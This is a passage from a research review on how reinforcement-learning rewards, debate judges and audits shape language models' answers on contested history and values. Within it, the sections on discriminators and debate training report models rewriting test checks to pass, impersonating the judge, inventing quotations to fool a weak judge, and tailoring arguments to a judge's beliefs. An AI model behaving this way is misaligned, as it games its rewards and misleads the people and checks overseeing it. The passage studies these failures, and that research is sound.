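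Under the tilting formula, even the general gap of 0.05 in the models trained on facts would turn a 50–50 split between two positions into 56% to 44% with β at 0.2, or 73% to 27% with β at 0.05. This assumes that a developer used the scores unchanged and trained to the optimum, which Fulay and colleagues did not try.

### How factuality rewards score an answer

Factuality rewards for long answers usually work claim by claim. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a search tool finds documents for each one, and a verifier decides whether the documents support it. If $S$ of $T$ claims have support, the answer's precision is $S/T$. A single safe claim can score 100%, so developers often add a reward for detail. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, describe a method called FactGRPO that uses the reward

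$$r=\frac{S}{1+T}+\lambda_1\log(1+S)+\lambda_2 J,$$

where $J$ is a judge's score for relevance and the two $\lambda$ coefficients set the weights of detail and relevance.

A model can raise the first term by adding safe facts. Suppose an answer about 1914 contains four supported dates and one unsupported judgement about blame. It earns $4/6$, or 0.67. Ten more supported dates raise this to $14/16$, or 0.88, although the judgement is no better supported. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced the method, they saw a related problem in 36% of its biographies, which contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the prompt.

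Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, built a verifier called FENCE and used it to train other models. FENCE labels each claim as supported, contradictory or unverified, and writes a short explanation. The training data come from the model's own answers:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and FENCE checks their claims.
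2. For each claim that fails, the model has to decide without documents whether the claim is factual. If it answers "unknown", it deletes the claim. Otherwise it uses FENCE's explanation to correct it.
3. FENCE scores the original and revised answers by their percentage of supported claims. The model first imitates the best answers, then learns to prefer higher-scoring answers to lower-scoring ones.

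For Llama3-8B-chat, this raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 51.0% to 65.4%. Correct facts per biography rose from 17.8 to 20.4, and errors fell from 17.2 to 10.8. The test used 100 prompts and the same search tools as the training.

The trained model wrote less about obscure people and more about famous ones. It also declined more often to write about obscure people, and almost never declined to write about the most famous. For biographies this seems sensible, since the model's accuracy improved at every level of fame and it knew less about obscure people to begin with.

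The effect could be less welcome on contested questions, where it might favour familiar accounts. Whether the model answers "unknown" in the second step depends on what it learned in pretraining, and it learns frequent facts better. A detail from a little-known account of a massacre might fail the check because no retrieved page mentions it. The model would then delete the detail if it answered "unknown", but it would correct errors in the familiar account and keep the rest. This is a conjecture, because Xie and colleagues measured the popularity of people, not of positions. The deletion rule also improved accuracy only slightly. When the model corrected every failed claim instead, 64.4% of its claims were supported, one point less than with the full method.

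For short answers, a verifier can compare the output with a reference answer. Wei and colleagues did this in TruthRL, using the three-valued reward that scores abstentions as zero. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of factual questions, in per cent. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
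| No documents: before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| No documents: abstention scored as wrong | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| No documents: three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| With documents: before training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| With documents: abstention scored as wrong | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| With documents: three-valued reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Without documents, training with the three-valued reward replaced wrong answers with abstentions and barely changed the number of correct answers. With documents, it also increased correct answers, but by less than the two-valued reward, which treated abstention as an error. The choice between two and three values therefore had a large effect on how often the model abstained when uncertain.

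All these questions had reference answers. Wei and colleagues also found that abstentions became rarer during training in groups of sampled answers that contained at least one correct answer. If the reference answer to a contested question is the leading position, most groups will contain an answer that counts as correct. Training would then tend to remove abstentions on contested questions, where they are appropriate.

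It is unclear how far the published gains generalise. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five other factuality methods and compared them on the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The only significant improvements over the starting model were in two cases on the long-answer tests. Two methods reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 18 and 25 percentage points. A model trained with one method learned to give one-word answers even when the prompt called for a long answer. It had first been trained to imitate short reference answers, and the reward model then accepted any output that appeared within the reference answer. The reproductions were not exact, and the FactGRPO run in the original set-up had only a tenth of the published training, so the results do not show that the methods fail at full scale. The comparison did not include TruthRL or FENCE.

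### What counts as evidence

Amatya and colleagues found that the evidence source, the judge model and the method of calculating recall each affected the scores more than any of the five training methods did. This is a problem even for biographies, and for a disputed war, where each side has its own newspapers and archives, the choice of source could determine which account is rewarded.

Some verifiers check facts against a language model's own memory instead of documents. The system in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) can use either memory or a Google search, and it checks only the facts on which two answers differ. With GPT-4o mini, it picked the better answer in 68.2% of pairs on a test of knowledge when it used memory, compared with 60.7% when it searched. Peng and colleagues suggest that noise in the search results explains the gap. But a verifier that relies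 on memory could add to the advantage that a position common in the corpus already has in the starting model.

| Verifier | Evidence | Possible verdicts on a claim or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Web pages found with a stored answer | Contradiction or no contradiction |
| Xie and colleagues | Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph | Supported, contradictory or unverified |
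| Wei and colleagues | A reference answer | Correct, wrong or abstained |
| Peng and colleagues | Google search or a model's memory | A score for each of two answers |

None of the four has a separate verdict for sources that disagree, although some recent fact-checking systems do. FENCE's training method also assumes that disagreement is rare. To add variety, Xie and colleagues fetched new documents for claims that people had already labelled, and kept them only if a larger model reached the same verdict from the new documents. They reasoned that a search will usually turn up support for a true claim and none for an invented one. This works for a claim about someone's birthday, but a search on whether Germany was mainly responsible for the First World War would turn up historians on both sides, and the procedure would keep only the documents that matched the existing label.

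Verifiers also make many mistakes. FENCE averaged 74.7% across ten benchmarks, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. On the benchmark drawn from experts' questions, FENCE scored 60.3%, and no other model in the comparison did better. When questions require expertise, a reward from such a verifier contains a lot of error, and nobody has measured whether the errors favour common positions.

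### Correct answers that are rarely tried

A perfect verifier would still have a limitation, because it can only reward answers that the model produces. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with puzzles in which the strength of the evidence is known exactly. A key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. A failed key is therefore ambiguous evidence. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after $k$ failures is

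$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.2^k},$$

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games by a player who switched to the hammer with exactly these probabilities. The models learned to do almost the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded them only for getting through the door, changed these figures to 10% and 77%. The models became more decisive than the evidence warranted because the reward depended on good choices, not accurate degrees of belief. This was an improvement here, since the key is the better choice after one failure and the hammer is better after two. On a contested question where the evidence modestly favours one answer, the same change would produce a misleading near-consensus among the model's answers.

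When the original games rarely showed the switch to the hammer, training made it rarer still. Nine of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned the switch when it appeared in one in 23 decisions after two failures. None of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in at most one in 232, and the small probability the models had given the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half. The switch was correct and rewarded in all these cases, but the models tried it too rarely to learn it.

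More training could overcome this. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had an even chance of success when they expected about 35 groups of attempts to include at least one success with the hammer. With four or eight times the usual training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the level of rarity where none had before. The threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles and changed with the training settings.

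A disputed death toll could resemble the chest if the records are good enough for a verifier to confirm the right figure. If a model nearly always repeats the wartime estimate, rewarding the correct figure may have no effect until the model happens to give it. Training would then favour the corpus majority even though the reward did not. The result does not extend to questions of value, where no answer can succeed as the hammer does.

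### A reward for moral reasoning

Moral dilemmas have no reference answer, but people can write rubrics that list what a good answer should consider. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MoReBench, a set of moral problems with such rubrics. One part of MoReBench contains everyday dilemmas, and the other requires reasoning within a named theory, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics.

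Each item $i$ in a rubric has a weight $w_i$, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. A judge sets $j_i$ to 1 if the answer does it and 0 if not. The reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_{w_i>0}w_i j_i}{\sum_{w_i>0}w_i}-\frac{\sum_{w_i<0}|w_i|j_i}{\sum_{w_i<0}|w_i|},$$

so it runs from −1 to 1. GPT-5 was too expensive as a judge during training. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate GPT-5's judgements. It agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the everyday dilemmas but only 69% of the time on the theories.

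The researchers compared FlowRL with four algorithms that maximise reward. FlowRL instead tries to give each answer a probability that rises with its reward. They expected it to do better because several answers to a dilemma may be defensible. The table shows the average score of a single answer.

| Algorithm | Dilemmas, Qwen | Dilemmas, Llama | Theories, Qwen | Theories, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
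| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DAPO, a reward-maximising method, came first in every column, but FlowRL beat the other three reward-maximising methods in three of the four columns. DAPO's lead over PPO was also larger than its lead over FlowRL. FlowRL was the only method of its kind in the comparison, so the results cannot separate the effect of the general approach from the details of each algorithm.

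The scores also give a varied model no credit for its variety. Even the second measure that Zhang and colleagues report, based on eight answers, is the average reward of the eight. A model that gave the same excellent answer eight times would beat one that defended several positions slightly less well. And FlowRL does not aim to represent every defensible position. Its target gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{br}$, where $b$ is a constant, and its training objective is equivalent to maximising

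$$\mathbb{E}[r]+\frac{1}{b}H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. If the rubric scores one position lower than another, FlowRL also produces it less often.

To explain the result, Zhang and colleagues plotted 500 high-reward answers per question, placing answers with similar meanings close together. In the six examples they show, answers to mathematical problems formed several separate clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas gathered in a single region. They conclude that good moral answers are less varied than good mathematical ones.

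### Ethics, rubric or judge

The concentration could reflect real moral agreement. In one of the dilemmas, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in exchange for a positive review of a poor dress. Zhang and colleagues compared six answers from three training methods, and all six recommended an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand. Most people probably agree that the blogger should not deceive her readers. A dilemma about euthanasia would be a harder test of whether good answers converge.

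But a rubric can produce the same concentration without any moral agreement. Suppose it gives 3 points for discussing the readers' trust, 2 for discussing the blogger's career, 2 for suggesting a third option and 3 for a clear recommendation. The compromise earns all 10 points and a reward of 1. An answer that defends strict honesty and argues that career prospects should carry no weight might earn 6 points and a reward of 0.6, though many philosophers would consider that position defensible. If the two answers start out equally common, training to the optimum with β at 0.2 makes the compromise about seven times as common as the strict answer. FlowRL's target has the same ratio when $b$ is 5.

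The six answers fit this explanation. Each described the situation, listed the advantages and disadvantages of two options, and ended with a compromise. An answer in this form satisfies a checklist well for any dilemma. Zhang and colleagues say the answers share a template, and they limit their conclusion to "the current RLVR reward mechanism".

The judge may add to the effect. It disagreed with GPT-5 on almost a third of judgements about the theories, where different moral outlooks should matter most. The plot does not help here because it covers only the everyday dilemmas. It also relies on a small model to measure similarity in meaning and on a two-dimensional projection that can distort distances. The answers to one dilemma all mention the same blogger, dress and brand, so they may look alike even when their conclusions differ.

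*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) suggests that the reward is the cause. Its verifier checks each answer relative to a role, so different roles can have different correct answers, and a second reward favours varied reasoning. Accuracy and diversity rose together in training. Because the method rewarded diversity directly, this result does not show that role-based scoring alone would have been enough.

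A better test would keep the dilemmas and change the rubric. Supporters of opposing positions could each write a strong answer, and the rubric's authors could check whether the judge scores them equally. If the scores were equal and training still converged, the more likely cause would be the algorithm or a real difference in the quality of other answers. If the scores differed, the loss of variety would begin with the rubric or the judge. Until someone runs this test, the concentration is better evidence about this reward than about ethics.

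### Adding human texts to a verifier

Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories with a reward that multiplied two scores. One score came from a discriminator, which was used to keep the stories close to human ones. The other came from a language model that replaced the verifier and compared each generated story with a human one. The stories still improved with the discriminator in place. According to a stronger judge not used in training, the share of comparisons they won rose from 2% to 22%. Training with the language model's score alone did slightly better on that measure.

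It also produced the least varied stories, based on GPT-5.5's labels of 200 stories for 15 features, including genre, tone and pacing. About 30% of its stories were overwritten or too descriptive, compared with almost none from the other methods. A reward can therefore narrow a model's output even on a task with no correct answer.

The discriminator also helped when the verifier had a loophole. In an arithmetic task, models could pass by rewriting the test that checked their program. With a standard penalty for departing from the starting model, more than 96% of outputs exploited this loophole at every penalty strength tried. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly early in training, then fell. Damani and colleagues think that once it became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as a sign of generated text. Training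 might likewise reduce stock evasions about complex causes if human historians rarely wrote that way.

The human examples were stories from an online forum, and Damani and colleagues kept those that readers had scored highly. A collection of political essays selected the same way would already favour popular positions, and a model that matched it perfectly would reproduce that preference.

Because the two scores are multiplied, a high discriminator score also cannot make up for rejection by the verifier. If only the majority position passes, every other position earns zero, however human it looks. A smaller difference in pass rates can still reduce a position's share. Suppose human texts divide 60, 30 and 10 per cent among three positions, and the verifier passes 50% of answers that take the rarest position and 80% of the others. If the discriminator is trained on passing answers and there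 is no divergence penalty, the model's answers settle at about 64%, 32% and 5%. The rarest position loses about half its share even though the discriminator is working as intended.

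## Trials of debate before judges with opposed beliefs

A factuality verifier can overlook an error that none of the retrieved pages mentions. Debate gives a second model a reason to look for such errors. Two models argue opposite sides of a question and try to refute each other, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which side is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they expected it to work because it is easier for a judge to assess a flaw that a debater points out than to find it unaided.

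The judge's verdict can serve directly as a reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both a solver, who answers a problem, and a critic, who attacks the answer. A weaker judge model then voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This is a falsification-based signal because an answer loses reward when the critic persuades the judge that it is wrong. However, the critic receives the same reward for a misleading objection that the judge believes as for a sound one.

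Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong about half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human feedback, where a rater sees an answer but no opponent's reply, so the comparison shows what the opponent adds.

Refutation may not be the main source of debate's benefit. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that on code and logic problems, most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdicts. They also found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

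### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, took their claims from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts had checked claims against scientific articles and labelled them true or false. They used GPT-4o to screen the claims for qualities including checkable facts, a false version that non-experts would find plausible, and some connection to people's existing beliefs, then chose 121 by hand. These included the claims that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks, and that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure.

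To find judges with opposed beliefs, the researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. In each session, a judge gave a verdict on one claim before and after three rounds of argument, in which GPT-4o played either the debaters or the consultant. Judges could ask questions but could not read the sources that the models cited. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

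| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

The abstract reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, which are the differences between final accuracy after debate and final accuracy after consultancy. During the debates themselves, accuracy rose by 6.9 points in the mainstream group and 7.0 among the sceptics. The 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and more than half of it existed before the sessions began. After allowing for starting accuracy, the advantage of debate over consultancy is 14.4 points among mainstream judges and 2.0 among sceptics.

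The two groups of judges benefited equally from debate but responded differently to consultancy. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, mainstream judges kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time, while sceptical judges kept it 60.9% of the time. Much of debate's advantage for mainstream judges therefore came from protecting them against a single misleading consultant.

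Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This weakens the comparison, because more careful and more practised judges might have done better under either method.

Before debate, the judges' opposed beliefs also made little difference to their verdicts, which were right 64.2% of the time in the mainstream group and 62.0% in the sceptical group. Someone who distrusts vaccines may have no view about men's antibodies. The trial shows that debate can help people with opposed outlooks, but it provides much less evidence about claims that a judge's outlook leads them to reject.

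Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges, some with personas based on the human judges' demographic details and beliefs. GPT-4o with a persona was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. All four figures were measured after debate, so they do not show how much debate helped the AI judges.

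In debates, personas did not make the AI judges' verdicts more like those of the people they imitated. The AI judges agreed with the human verdicts 66.1% of the time with personas and 67.9% without them. Two judges who were right 78% and 70% of the time, and whose errors were unrelated, would already agree on about 61% of claims. In consultancy, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

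### A control for what judges already believe

A judge who gives the right verdict after a debate may have already known the answer. To address this problem, Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). The statements covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few non-specialists know well.

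Each topic also had a true and a false general belief. On supersonic aircraft, for example, the false belief was that nobody has built a reliable one. This belief makes it easier to accept that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s than that it banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. About half the judges started with the true general belief and half with the false one. Each judge chose between the two specific statements before and after the debate, so the researchers could count how often judges corrected a mistake and how often they abandoned a right answer. Each human participant saw only one debate or consultancy. The debaters were both Claude Opus 4.5 and did not know what the judge believed.

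Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but changed little after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group's initial accuracy was unusually low. With two options, judges who ignored the debate and guessed at random would have reached about 50%, so some of the 16-point gain may not be due to the arguments. In another group, judges watched a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. Their accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, which was not significantly better than chance.

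Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. When they combined the verdicts of human judges by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before groups of two to four people talked it over and 62.2% afterward.

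For the AI panels, the researchers put a true or false general belief into each judge's instructions and gave one side a majority of one. Neither voting nor increasing the panel from three judges to seven significantly improved accuracy. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even without that requirement, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority.

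This conformity did not favour the truth. In the three-judge panels, minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while minority judges with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the improvement. Still, a panel of copies of one model has the same problem as a majority-vote reward, since the judges are likely to share their errors.

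### Why judge models responded differently

The same debates affected AI judges very differently. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after debate. In the right-hand column, half the judges were told to hold the true general belief and half the false one.

| Judge model | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 to 79.0 | 52.3 to 50.8 |
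| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 to 90.4 | 51.5 to 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 to 84.9 | 53.8 to 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 to 91.3 | 50.3 to 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 to 96.0 | 52.5 to 53.8 |

Only three of these changes are statistically significant: the gain for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one.

Prior knowledge probably explains part of the difference between people and models. Without an assigned belief, the models in the table already chose the right statement at least 84% of the time, so they had little to learn from a debate. Human judges knew much less about the subjects and had more to learn.

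Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debaters, while small open models may be too weak to evaluate the arguments. Gemma-3-4B, the worst case, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. But people benefited even though their gap with the debaters was presumably the largest, and the researchers did not vary the gap on its own. Evaluating a debate may also be unfamiliar to models trained to answer questions directly.

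The instructions are another possible cause. They told each judge to respond authentically from its assigned belief, but also to revise that belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Models may have resolved this conflict differently.

The averages for assigned beliefs also hide movements in opposite directions. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 judges slightly further towards the belief they started with. Their accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with the false belief, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. If these verdicts were used as rewards, the choice of judge model would affect whether training corrected or strengthened a mistaken belief.

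### When there is no established answer

In both trials, the researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it matched a label they had fixed before the debate. Rahman and colleagues included only claims that could be verified against reliable sources. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised subjects because many have no objective answer, so a judge who changed sides would not necessarily have judged better. The results therefore show whether debate persuades people to accept an established answer, but not what it does when there is none.

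An established answer may also be easier to defend than a contested position. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters web sources to cite for each version of a claim. Sources for the true version were plentiful, but finding sources for the false version often required targeted searches of unreliable sites. For most of these claims, the version labelled true probably matched both expert consensus and the most common position online. The trial cannot show whether judges responded to better evidence or to the larger amount of material on one side.

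Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why a judge's prior beliefs matter more when the evidence is inconclusive. For positions $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{debate})}{P(B\mid\text{debate})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times L,$$

where $L$ is how much more strongly the arguments support $A$ than $B$. If neither side can refute the other and their arguments are equally strong, $L$ is 1 and the judge ends with the belief it started with.

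Suppose a judge model has absorbed the majority position from its training texts and gives it a probability of 60%. If the judge votes for that position 60% of the time, its verdicts amplify the position in the same way as a reward based on the share of supporting sources. If it always votes for the side it considers more probable, its verdicts work like a reward for the majority position only, which nearly eliminates the other side. A judge with the opposite belief would push the model being trained the other way after the same debate.

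The earlier *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 145 questions with no right answer, drawn mostly from collections of moral dilemmas. Four models debated each question in every pairing and argued both sides. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective. It gave 24 verdicts per question and agreed with itself 84.5% of the time on average. If that figure is the share of verdicts that went to the more frequent winner, random verdicts would score about 58%.

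The researchers infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, because changing the debaters made little difference. But they did not measure those beliefs, and one side of a dilemma may be easier to defend. They also discarded questions on which any of the four debaters gave inconsistent answers, which may have removed the harder ones.

Another of their results supports the inference. Debaters won more often when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand, even though a separate model rated their arguments for the opposite position as clearer and more relevant. If the better argument usually won, they should have won more often when arguing against the position they favoured. A likely explanation is that the debaters and the judge had similar leanings, perhaps because they were trained on similar texts.

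When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a debater's own view, the debater often chose to defend the judge's side. Debaters rarely changed sides without such a description. These models had not been trained on the debate verdicts. Rewarding a model for winning could strengthen this tendency, and the model would then learn the judge's opinions along with any skill in refutation.

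### Training on the verdicts

No published study appears to have trained a model on debate verdicts over contested claims. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used questions about the content of a text instead. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) and *ToMAP* (2025) used two-sided topics, but they rewarded models for how far they changed another model's opinion, and no judge decided which side had won.

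El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) came closest to contested politics. They had two models with about 8 billion parameters write campaign statements for real candidates, showed pairs of statements to 20 simulated voters, and trained the models on whichever statement most voters preferred. The trained versions beat the originals in roughly 52% to 55% of comparisons. The share of statements containing disinformation rose from 5.7% to about 7% for the Qwen model and from 5.1% to 6.4% for the Llama model. Training on an audience's approval can therefore make false claims more common. No opponent answered the statements, so the experiment did not test whether rebuttals would have prevented this.

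Work by Kenton and colleagues suggests that a critic can help, at least in mathematics. When they trained a solver on the judge's verdicts without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers before training was a third complete. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used an answer key.

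The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solver's answer, and the judge accepted them. The researchers could detect these failures by comparing the verdicts with the right answers. They write that persuasive but unsound arguments may be harder for a judge to recognise in some cases, including questions of value and ambiguous correctness. On such questions, a rising win rate could mean that the critic was finding real flaws or that it had learned what the judge already believed, and researchers would have no right answers to check against.

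## Observations of released models on history, territory and values

Researchers audit a released model by asking it many questions and classifying the answers. An audit can show which account of a war or a border the model gives users, and whether that account changes with the wording or language of the question. But to call an answer wrong, an auditor needs a reference to compare it with, and on a contested question the choice of reference can determine the result.

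### Accounts of historical events

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 events from 45 countries and regions, nearly all from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event they wrote two short accounts. The factual reference summarises mainstream scholarship, and the revisionist reference summarises a distortion that a government or political movement has promoted. For the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, the factual reference describes a waste tank explosion that spread radiation across the Urals, and the revisionist reference gives the Soviet line that there was at most a small industrial accident.

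A language model turned each event into eleven requests, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Five models responded. Three other models then compared each response with both references and judged whether it was closer to the factual one. The table gives the percentage of responses that most judges did not consider closer to the factual reference.

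| Model | Neutral requests | Requests for the revisionist account |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6 | 96.9 |

Few of the failed responses endorsed the revisionist account outright, so the range from 10.6% to 31.6% is not a rate of historical denial. When the judges graded the failures, outright endorsements made up 0.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's and 4.2% of Mistral-7B's, or roughly 0.1% and 1.3% of all their responses. Some other failures were mild. The judges graded 24.8% of Qwen3-32B's failures as mostly factual.

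Omission and euphemism were far more common than denial, accounting for 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, 49.2% of the DeepSeek model's and 44.3% of Mistral-7B's. Such a response might describe a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". Another large group of failures showed false balance, treating the two accounts as equally valid. Ortu and colleagues call omission the main failure in every model, but their figures show that false balance was more common in Grok-3-mini. False balance made up 44.7% of that model's failures, and omission and false balance together made up at most 86.3% in any model, so omission accounted for at most 41.6%.

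Failure rates also varied by type of request. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and lowest for fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters. A post of 280 characters has to leave most things out, and a debate request asks for both sides, so part of the omission and false balance comes from the task itself. Some failures were inventions. One museum label about a Soviet industrial accident in 1957 described a burst dam, which matches neither the scholarly account nor the Soviet one. The neutral requests may have made accuracy easier, because the model that wrote them was given the factual reference and told to reflect mainstream consensus.

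Ortu and colleagues wrote the factual references themselves, mostly from English-language or Western academic sources and without a professional historian, which risked errors. In one published entry, the title places Guinea's "Cultural Revolution" in 1960, but the factual reference says that the government launched it in 1968. Among the countries with at least 30 events, Guinea had by far the highest failure rate, 38.4%, compared with 12.2% for Russia and the Soviet Union and 11.4% for Germany. Ortu and colleagues suggest that thin documentation in the training texts could explain the difference, but weaker references could also explain it. Human raters checked only 30 responses, on which the judges' majority verdict matched the human majority 86.2% of the time.

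The references also limit what the audit can show about consensus bias. Each is meant to summarise expert consensus, so a model that repeated the consensus on every event, whatever the evidence, would get a perfect score. That standard is sensible for the Holocaust, but it means the audit cannot detect a model that follows a mistaken consensus. The audit was also not designed to find popular accounts that specialists have overturned. Testing for those would require another set of events, chosen because the most widely copied account is wrong.

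### Credit for inventions

For some disputes, an auditor can assess models' answers without a factual reference. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages who was responsible for 21 inventions and discoveries with rival claimants from different nations, such as the radio, the telephone and printing with movable type. They analysed 75,896 answers.

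The models' answers usually reflected the dispute. Overall, 60.5% left the credit open, 34.9% named a main claimant along with a rival or a note that people disagree, and only 4.6% presented one claimant as settled fact.

The language of the question affected which rival claimants appeared in the answers. Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours as the inventor of radio, appeared in 85% of the relevant answers to questions in Russian and in about half of those in other languages. Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, appeared 19 percentage points more often in Chinese, and the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont appeared 15 points more often in Portuguese. Bell, Newton, the Wright brothers and Marconi appeared in 98% to 100% of answers in every language. After adjusting for answer length, question form and the claimants' prominence, Guey and colleagues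 found that asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of naming that claimant by about 80%.

Translating the question does not change the evidence for Popov's claim. Unless Russian readers have more need to hear about him, the rates at which models name him in Russian and in other languages cannot both reflect that evidence. The comparison therefore reveals a bias without settling who invented radio, although it does not show which rate is better. Guey and colleagues say that the models may only be reproducing how often a name and an invention occur together in each language's texts. If so, the corpus contains a different majority for each language, and claimants who are famous everywhere have an advantage in every language. The audit did not include counts from the training texts that could confirm this.

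### Territorial disputes

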